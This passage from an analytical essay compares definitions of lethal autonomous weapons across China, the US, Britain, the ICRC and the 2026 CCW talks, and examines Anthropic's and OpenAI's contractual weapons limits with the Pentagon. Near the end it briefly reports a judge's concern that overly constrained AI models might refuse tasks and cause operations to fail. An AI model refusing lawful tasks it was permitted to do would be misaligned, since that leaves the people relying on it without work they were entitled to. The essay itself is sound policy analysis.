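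The munition without its button attacks only radars and learns nothing, so it lacks two of the five traits and falls outside China's proposed ban. It doesn't count as acceptable under the paper either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper has no rule for a weapon in this gap. China could add one in a sentence, for example by making every lethal system that people can't suspend unacceptable. This would be a real restriction based on a test that China has already written down.

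The paper gives several reasons for a narrow approach. The technology has civilian uses, and a broader discussion would bring more disagreement and make any result less likely. The CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. A reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomously it flies, and general prohibitions could weaken a country's legitimate defences. China also asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, effectively admitting that two of its five traits are unfinished.

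Some of these are good reasons for some limit on the definition. But restricting it to weapons that select and attack targets already excludes the reconnaissance drone, without requiring the other traits, least of all that the weapon kill indiscriminately.

### A ban on use, when conditions are ripe

China's proposal is also narrow in that it would ban only the use of the weapons. On 13 April 2018, a few days after submitting its paper, the Chinese delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, reported that the delegation had stressed the ban was "limited to use only". Kania notes that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with them.

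The two announcements are consistent, because a state under such a ban could still develop, build, stockpile and perhaps sell the weapons. Bans on use alone have precedents, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on poison gas, and they prohibit the act that kills people. But they do little to reassure rivals, because a state with a full arsenal can start using it as soon as it changes its mind.

The Chinese military's official dictionary also had a broader term, "artificial intelligence weapon", which it defined in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The radar-hunting munition would probably meet this definition. Kania cautions that the definition was already old by 2018, and a dictionary entry serves a different purpose from a treaty. Still, China had workable wording to draw on if that was all it needed.

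She suggests two motives for China's diplomatic position. China may have wanted to sound sympathetic to a ban while keeping its freedom to develop the weapons, and it may have hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue. She infers both motives from China's public behaviour. In 2016, China had backed a binding protocol on the use of these weapons. Its paper of April 2018 omitted that support, and its delegation partly restored it within days. These changes suggest indecision at least as much as a plan.

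China later added a condition, saying in 2024 that it would back a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Mako reports a similar phrase from October 2025. By this China means that states must first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. But the CCW decides by consensus, so states cannot reach that agreement without China. China can therefore largely decide for itself when conditions are ripe, although the phrase seems to describe outside circumstances.

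### American judgment and British understanding

The United States uses a far broader definition. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The munition with the abort button is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, though it falls well outside China's definition of an unacceptable one.

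The Pentagon can use such a broad definition because the directive doesn't ban the weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets rules for testing and training, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

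"Appropriate" is vague, and American officials have defended it as deliberately flexible. In a paper for the expert group in August 2018, the United States argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level may differ even between functions of the same weapon. A computer may do some of them better than a person. On this view, an operator can exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch, without approving each target. But the directive gives no example of a level that would be too low and leaves that decision to the Pentagon's reviewers. Even with exact knowledge of how the munition works, and of who launched it and why, an outsider couldn't tell whether it complied.

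Britain, by contrast, defined autonomy very narrowly. Its 2011 military doctrine described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction, and added that such systems would in effect be self-aware. It classed a machine that followed rules, however complicated, as automated. An autonomous aircraft in this sense, if ordered to keep enemy air defences busy for an afternoon, would have to understand the purpose of the order and decide for itself whether to jam, deceive, attack or wait. The radar-hunting munition can't do this, so it wasn't autonomous under the British definition, even without its abort button.

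This definition let Britain say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, without giving up anything that engineers could build at the time. The doctrine's stated purpose was to separate automated machines, whose behaviour people can predict, from machines whose individual actions people may not be able to predict. That distinction is reasonable, but it is a poor way to define what a state promises not to build. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, but the Ministry of Defence declined to change it.

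The ministry later dropped the definition without replacing it. Its 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". When a second Lords committee asked for a definition in 2023, the ministry answered that a narrow one might soon become outdated and could hinder the international talks. The earlier definition supports the first point. In 2011, a machine that could turn a general instruction into its own plan was a distant prospect. AI agents now do this routinely, and people can argue about whether they understand the instruction.

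Japan's position is similar. In May 2024 it told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement at all, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the CCW talks. Somebody has to launch the munition, so on a literal reading even the version without an abort button has some human involvement. Japan also said that it wanted effective rules more than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part.

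### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments have tried to avoid the question of how autonomous a machine is by asking what people must still do. Article 36, a British organisation, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Mako explains that it requires people to keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing and attacking targets. The legal news service Jurist reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the phrase in its statement after the CCW conference of November 2026.

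This shifts the argument more than it settles it, because "sufficient" and "meaningful" are as vague as "appropriate". They leave unclear whether the operator of the munition has meaningful control if the button works but the screen shows only a moving dot. They also leave unclear whether a person has meaningful control while supervising fifty drones, or with four seconds to object.

American officials have had a more basic objection, that someone can control a weapon while exercising almost no judgment, for example by approving every strike by reflex. The American wording has the opposite weakness, because a commander may exercise careful judgment before launching a munition and have no control over what it finds six hours later.

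The ICRC has responded by specifying what control consists of. Its longstanding proposals include limits on the kinds of target, how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it makes. It also wants bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and on those that target people. Some of these rules could be checked, such as whether a drone may search one square kilometre for ten minutes or a hundred for a day, though governments would still have to agree on the figures. Predictability is harder to check, because every weapon sometimes behaves in ways its users don't expect.

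The munition fares very differently under these texts:

| Text | Does it cover the munition with an abort button? | What it asks for if so |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | No | Prohibition |
| US directive, 2023 | Yes | Design rules, testing and senior review |
| British doctrine, 2011 | No | Britain would not develop it |
| ICRC proposals | Yes | Limits on use, or a ban if it is unpredictable or targets people |

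Of the three governments, the one with a broad definition promises the least about the weapons its definition covers. The other two each renounced something, but under definitions that excluded nearly everything. Only the ICRC, which has no weapons to give up, combines a broad definition with a demand for bans.

Negotiators have combined the rival terms "judgment" and "control". In a paper included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the group's chair writes of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes each side's preferred term, and "context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either is required, as "appropriate" does in the American directive. Governments can still disclaim afterwards what the wording seems to concede. Turkey's delegate said of the group's final report, according to a United Nations transcript,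 that its references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). In Turkey's view, they also did not require constant direct control throughout a weapon's use.

### The definition of September 2026

That report, adopted by the expert group on 4 September 2026, describes the weapons in terms every delegation could accept. An early draft from 2024 covered a weapon that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it without human intervention. The final version, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select *and* attack targets without an operator intervening, and that can cause death. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

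The final text drops the "or", so a weapon counts only if the machine does both of the first two jobs. Under the 2024 draft, one might have been enough, for instance if a person told the machine to attack a certain tank and it had to work out which of several vehicles that was. Excluding weapons that do only one of these jobs seems sensible for an ordinary guided missile, whose user picks out a ship and fires.

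It is less clear whether the munition is covered. An operator who marks a large square containing an unknown number of radars hasn't chosen a specific target, so the weapon is covered. If the operator knows that the square contains exactly one radar, and knows where it is, then a person arguably chose the target and the machine only carried out the choice. The same drone can therefore be covered or not depending on what its operator knew. That is defensible in a rule about use, because responsibility often depends on what people know. It would be awkward in a promise not to build, because a manufacturer can't predict what a future operator will know.

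Even so, the description is much wider than China's five traits, since it doesn't require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or capable of learning. China did not block it, probably in part because the report attached no prohibition to it. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on what states should prohibit or restrict, and had mostly confirmed general principles of the laws of war.

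### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, to decide what the expert group should do next. The group's existing instructions, quoted in a United Nations (2025) report, were to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument, again by consensus, while leaving the instrument's legal nature open. In Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula". It allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same document, and each side could hope for the outcome it preferred.

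Before the conference, both sides were quite definite about what they wanted. In October seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, called for a new protocol to be negotiated within a year. However, Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that their proposal listed no specific prohibitions or restrictions.

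In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version of the text by the end of 2029. Russia, according to Jurist, maintained that existing law covered the technology.

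Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise on timing in late October. The changes that followed started from this proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces them through the closed meetings.

| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
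| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol"; new rules only "where necessary" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday, into the night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
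| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Early in the conference week, a clear majority supported Schialer's draft, which Løvold (2026) had described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* when it appeared. Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols under it. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold is openly disappointed with the result and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the official final document, which does not contain the word "negotiate", supports this account of the outcome.

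The most important word lost was "protocol". Under the CCW, a protocol is a treaty that binds the states that join it, whereas an "instrument" may be a treaty or non-binding advice. "Instrument" is more general than vague, since both clearly qualify, and reading the word more closely won't show which one the group will produce.

The change of verb probably matters less than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The noun "convention" made that mandate firm. Russia's reported objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is odder, because the CCW's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Without the phrase, the group could meet its instructions with a text that only restates existing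 law.

Under the final document, the group must draft an instrument by consensus, but the document doesn't specify what kind. The text is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, with a recommendation on the text's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. According to 日本時事新聞, the deadline matches Schialer's draft and the number of days matches the American proposal, but neither side got what it wanted on legal force.

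This is what we would expect to see if bargaining caused the constructive ambiguity. The early drafts were more precise than the last one, the vaguest words replaced the disputed ones, and the parties were clearer when they spoke for themselves. Everyone in the room understood what had happened, but people outside it could more easily misunderstand. For example, Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) and Løvold's article about Russia and the United States blocking legal rules report the same decision.

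Switzerland defended the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that "even in today's deeply divided world, multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". The foreign ministry in Bern called the outcome a significant step forward, as Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported. All the main military powers had agreed that there should be a text. The ministry said most states had wanted a mandate for a binding text, but the consensus rule made that impossible to achieve immediately. It acknowledged that the main work was still to come.

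The Swiss have a point if the group's new instructions are compared with its previous ones. The group had three years to collect elements of an instrument and now has two years to write one, and it must also answer the question of a protocol. One diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies already use such weapons.

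The weak point in the Swiss defence is that the consensus rule also applies to the 2028 report, so the states that kept "protocol" out of the mandate can keep it out of the recommendation. The General Assembly, however, votes by majority. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. States that want firmer wording could write a treaty in the Assembly, or in a process of their own, and define the weapons as broadly as they liked. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the October resolution, while China abstained.

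## Weapons limits in AI companies' principles and military contracts

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. Staff had pushed for the promise, and several thousand had signed a letter protesting against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. The company decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

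The qualifier "principal purpose" excludes much from the promise. Software that aims a rifle is principally meant to injure, but software that sorts drone video for an air force is for analysis, even if an air strike follows. It's therefore unclear whether the promise would have covered Maven itself. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

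The qualifier became looser as the technology changed, although nobody edited it. In 2018 most AI products did one job, and people could sensibly ask what the job was. A general-purpose model isn't principally for injuring anyone, but an army can still build it into a targeting system. The question is then what "implementation" means, and here the sentence is ambiguous. If "principal" applies to both nouns, a model that people mostly use to write emails and code passes the test, whatever a few armies do with it. If it applies only to "purpose", one army's targeting system might be a breach. (The diplomats who in 1899 renounced projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread poison gas left themselves even more room.)

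Even so, the promise seems to have led Google to pass up business. In October 2018 the company declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the certifications it needed.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. The new principles offer "appropriate human oversight" instead. Google needed nobody's consent for the change. But a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't restrict it, so the deletion is modest evidence that the old wording still restricted Google, if only because employees could quote it.

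### Anthropic's two exceptions

A year later, the Pentagon tried to remove another company's limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

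On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Anthropic three days to give up its remaining limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically.

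A person is usually said to be *in* the loop if the machine needs approval for each attack, *on* the loop if the person can watch and veto, and *out* of it otherwise. The word "entirely" suggests that a weapon falls outside the definition if a supervisor has a veto, though the definition doesn't specify how much supervision is enough. The loitering munition with an abort button, which searches a marked area for radars and dives on one, would then be only partly autonomous. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. Without its button and radio link, the munition would be fully autonomous, unless launching it counts as being in the loop. So the definition is much wider than China's five traits and narrower than the Pentagon's, which includes weapons that an operator supervises.

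The refusal also depends on conditions that could change. Amodei's main reason was that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He allowed that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said they need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". Once the models are reliable and the guardrails exist, Anthropic could supply the weapons without contradicting anything it has said. It didn't say how reliable the models must be or who would measure their reliability. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance doesn't depend on such conditions. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that where it is legal, the law hasn't caught up with AI.

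Anthropic also offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon didn't accept. The offer shows that the limit concerns supply and use, since a pledge not to develop such weapons would have ruled that research out.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly" supply a product that endangered "America's warfighters and civilians". It is unclear whether "America's" applies to the civilians, so the promise may not cover foreign civilians, such as those living where American drones fly. "Knowingly" also limits the promise, because Anthropic can know little about how the military uses its models. The district court found that the company can't see the military's prompts, can't alter or shut down a model once it is deployed, and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. Anthropic will therefore seldom know that it is supplying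 a product that endangers people. But "knowingly" qualifies only Anthropic's public promise about its own conduct. The contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, as the court described it, applied to the customer and didn't depend on what Anthropic knew.

Anthropic's weapons limit forbids rather little. The Pentagon could use Claude to plan operations, rank targets for an officer to approve, and probably run weapons that someone supervises. It couldn't let Claude choose and attack targets with nobody able to step in.

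### A limit that follows the customer's rules

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." This red line has no qualifier, but it also doesn't define "autonomous weapons." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that people can't agree on what the term means. Under the Pentagon's definition, the red line would be stricter than Anthropic's limit.

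The contract is much looser. It opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the Pentagon from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure. The three texts treat the same uses differently:

| Use of the model | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's contract clause |
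|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks targets for an officer who approves each attack | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Picks and attacks targets while an operator can abort | Probably allowed | Forbidden, if "autonomous" has the Pentagon's meaning | Allowed unless the rules require more human control |
| Picks and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed unless the rules require human control |

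The contract clause borrows its content from other rules. If those rules forbid a use, the contract forbids it too, and if they allow it, so does the contract. One of the three sources, "Department policy", belongs to the customer. Suppose a contract is meant to stop a model from launching strikes that no person has approved, and compare three ways of writing it:

| Wording of the limit | Policy requires approval of every strike | Department later drops that requirement | Policy never required approval |
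|---|---|---|---|
| "where Department policy requires human control" | Bars unapproved strikes | Bars nothing | Bars nothing |
| "where Department policy, as it stood on the date of signing, requires human control" | Bars unapproved strikes | Still bars them | Bars nothing |
| "no strike without a person's approval" | Bars unapproved strikes | Still bars them | Bars them |

The last column may be closest to the real situation. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American officials distinguish from control. On a strict reading, the directive may never "require human control" in the contract's sense.

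A contract limit that exactly copies an existing rule still gives a company some recourse. An outside supplier ordinarily has no say when the Pentagon breaks its own policy, but the clause in OpenAI's contract entitles it to end the agreement if that happens. If the Pentagon changes the policy first, however, acting under the new version does not breach the contract.

The rules may well change, in either direction. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that in December 2026 officials were working to near-term deadlines to set up the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A department organising itself around autonomous warfare has some reason to want permissive rules. Congress has considered firmer ones, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)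 describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and terminate its action. If Congress enacted that text, OpenAI's clause would become a good deal stricter without anyone amending the contract. But the same committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

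### Cloud, software and staff

OpenAI flatly denies that the deal lets the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons. It bases this denial only partly on the contract, and argues that other arrangements protect its red lines better than contract wording can.

The models run only on remote cloud servers, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. The cloud restriction is a real obstacle for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, or one that has to react in a fraction of a second. It is less of an obstacle for a weapon that stays in contact. A model on a distant server could choose a target and send its coordinates to a simple guided missile with no AI of its own. The restriction therefore rules out some fully autonomous weapons but only makes others harder to build.

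OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. It "retains full discretion" over this software and can update it. The software may be the most important safeguard, because OpenAI could set it to enforce the unqualified red line even where the contract would allow the use. Anthropic had nothing like it on military systems, where a monitor recorded risk scores that the company couldn't read. But a classifier checks requests and answers, and may not be able to detect whether a list of coordinates is going to an officer or straight to a launcher. The contract also permits "all lawful purposes", and it's unclear from the published extract which provision would prevail if the software blocked a lawful use that the Pentagon badly wanted.

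OpenAI's third safeguard is to have engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They might notice a misuse that software misses, but OpenAI has published nothing that gives them a veto, and clearance rules would limit what they could tell outsiders.

These safeguards depend on OpenAI continuing to want them. They are valuable because they make it easier for the company to keep its promise if it chooses to, but the public can't inspect any of them.

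### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its systems must therefore meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

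Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words don't freeze the law. Their simplest point is that contracts that freeze the law normally do so explicitly. Investment agreements between companies and foreign governments sometimes contain a *freezing clause*, which provides that only the laws in force on the day of signing will apply. Such a clause would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already had that meaning, and the published extract doesn't contain one.

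Howard and Versweyveld also cite several Supreme Court cases, some of which support their argument better than others. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had given a couple free passes for life in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. They conclude that lawfulness depends on the law at the time a party performs the contract. But the new law in that case made the promised act illegal, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become more permissive. A promise to do less than the law allows normally remains binding when the law is relaxed. For example, a tenant who has agreed not to smoke indoors is still bound by that agreement after the city repeals its smoking ban.

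For the same reason, their argument that a government can't contract away its power to legislate proves less than they suggest. If the Pentagon promised not to use one supplier's product in one way, Congress could still pass any law it liked.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer parallel. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress abolished in 1989. The banks' agreements required them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. As Howard and Versweyveld read the case, that clause obliged the banks to follow the law as it changed. The Court also held the government liable for breaking its specific promise about accounting. So a general reference to applicable law includes later changes to that law, but breaking a specific promise can still entitle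 the other party to damages after the law has changed. OpenAI's weapons clause looks like a general reference.

The best evidence for OpenAI is that the contract cites the directive as "dtd 25 January 2023", which suggests a particular edition. The sentence with that citation provides that AI in such systems "must undergo" rigorous testing, and "must" in a contract usually creates a duty, so Howard and Versweyveld seem too quick to dismiss the sentence as a mere description of existing policy. But the date is attached only to this sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Even if a court held the parties to the 2023 edition, it would most naturally hold them only to the testing requirements, and a weapon that passed the tests could still operate without human control.

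Judging by the published text, Howard and Versweyveld are probably right about the outcome. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called everything after "all lawful use" window dressing. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time. A few words in the published text, such as "as in effect on 27 February 2026", would have settled the matter. An unreleased part of the contract may contain a clause that freezes the policies in this way, though it would be odd for OpenAI to publish only the weaker language.

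### "Intentionally"

The contract's surveillance terms did change. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", another limit taken from existing law. On 2 March, after several days of criticism, OpenAI announced an addition that the Pentagon had accepted. The added terms provide that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

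The new clause is in some ways stricter than OpenAI's own red line, which covers only *mass* domestic surveillance, since it would also cover the deliberate tracking of a single person. The reference to purchased data matters most, because Amodei had objected that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If the clause forbids using the model on such records, it forbids something the law allows.

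The word "intentionally" has a legitimate use, because an analyst reading a foreign spy network's messages will come across Americans who wrote to it, and a flat ban on handling their data would make ordinary foreign intelligence work impossible. American surveillance law similarly forbids agencies to target Americans intentionally under certain foreign intelligence powers, but lets them keep some of the data they collect on Americans incidentally. This has allowed agencies to collect a great many Americans' messages without targeting anyone in the country. A breach of OpenAI's clause also depends on the user's intent, which neither a classifier nor an engineer can easily establish. A limit on data volume, or a ban on searching the results for an American's name, would have been easier to check.

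The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They may mean only that the ban agrees with the law, or that it extends no further than the law does. The second sentence supports the first reading, because it applies the ban to purchases that are currently legal. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

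The weapons clause got no such addition. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and wasn't planning to use the system for it. The Pentagon may therefore have agreed to the surveillance language because it gave up little by doing so, and kept its freedom on weapons because it expects to use that freedom.

### The case for "any lawful use"

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include the words "any lawful use". The principle behind it is democratic, since the armed forces answer to an elected president and to the elected Congress that makes the law, while a company answers to its owners. If each supplier could add its own rules, the limits on how the country fights would depend on which firm had won the contract. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

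There is also a practical argument about reliability in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a December 2025 meeting, that the Pentagon would call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line, which no commander under attack would want to do. Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July, according to Fortune (2026), that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them and would have to depend on the supplier's good faith. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

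The objection to phoning the supplier during an operation is a good one, but it applies mainly to exceptions made at the supplier's discretion. Commanders can plan around a fixed limit, as they do with an aircraft's maximum load, and they can buy another product for the jobs it excludes. A vague limit that the supplier interprets during an operation is worst for them. By this reasoning, the Pentagon should have wanted Anthropic's restrictions to be more precise, and it did exchange draft contract language with the company for three months.

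Anthropic denied wanting a role in military operations. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The district court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms. It also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before use, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An objection based on opacity would therefore apply to OpenAI's models as well.

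The democratic argument is harder to answer, and Anthropic partly accepted it, since Amodei agreed that the Pentagon may choose contractors that share its vision. The remaining dispute is whether the law is an adequate limit when AI can do things that legislators never considered. An "any lawful use" standard also becomes stricter or looser as the law changes.

### What the refusal cost

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on their latest contract draft.

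Anthropic had held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It told the district court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

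Those figures are the company's own and assume the broadest version of the ban. Amodei had argued publicly on 5 March that the letter was much narrower and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. The public refusal may also have attracted some customers and recruits. But Hegseth had threatened both the designation and the wider exclusion two days before Anthropic refused, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. It could have sold Claude without the two limits and had an obvious reason to do so. Its weapons limit is therefore a substantive pledge, although it is narrow and may not last.

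The Pentagon may have resisted Anthropic's limits on principle, with no plans to cross them, so its reaction doesn't prove that it wanted to do what Anthropic forbade. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, increasingly thought the terms of the OpenAI deal "were not substantive restrictions", which would explain why the Pentagon signed. But personal hostility could also explain why it treated the companies differently, so the deal doesn't prove that OpenAI gave way.

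Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it, and the courts have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

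On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable, given the company's refusal to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, though a model's own training might still lead it to refuse a task.

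Both cases concern how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its demands, not what "fully autonomous" means. The answer affects what the next company risks by making such a pledge. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

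## "AGI" and "superintelligence" as thresholds

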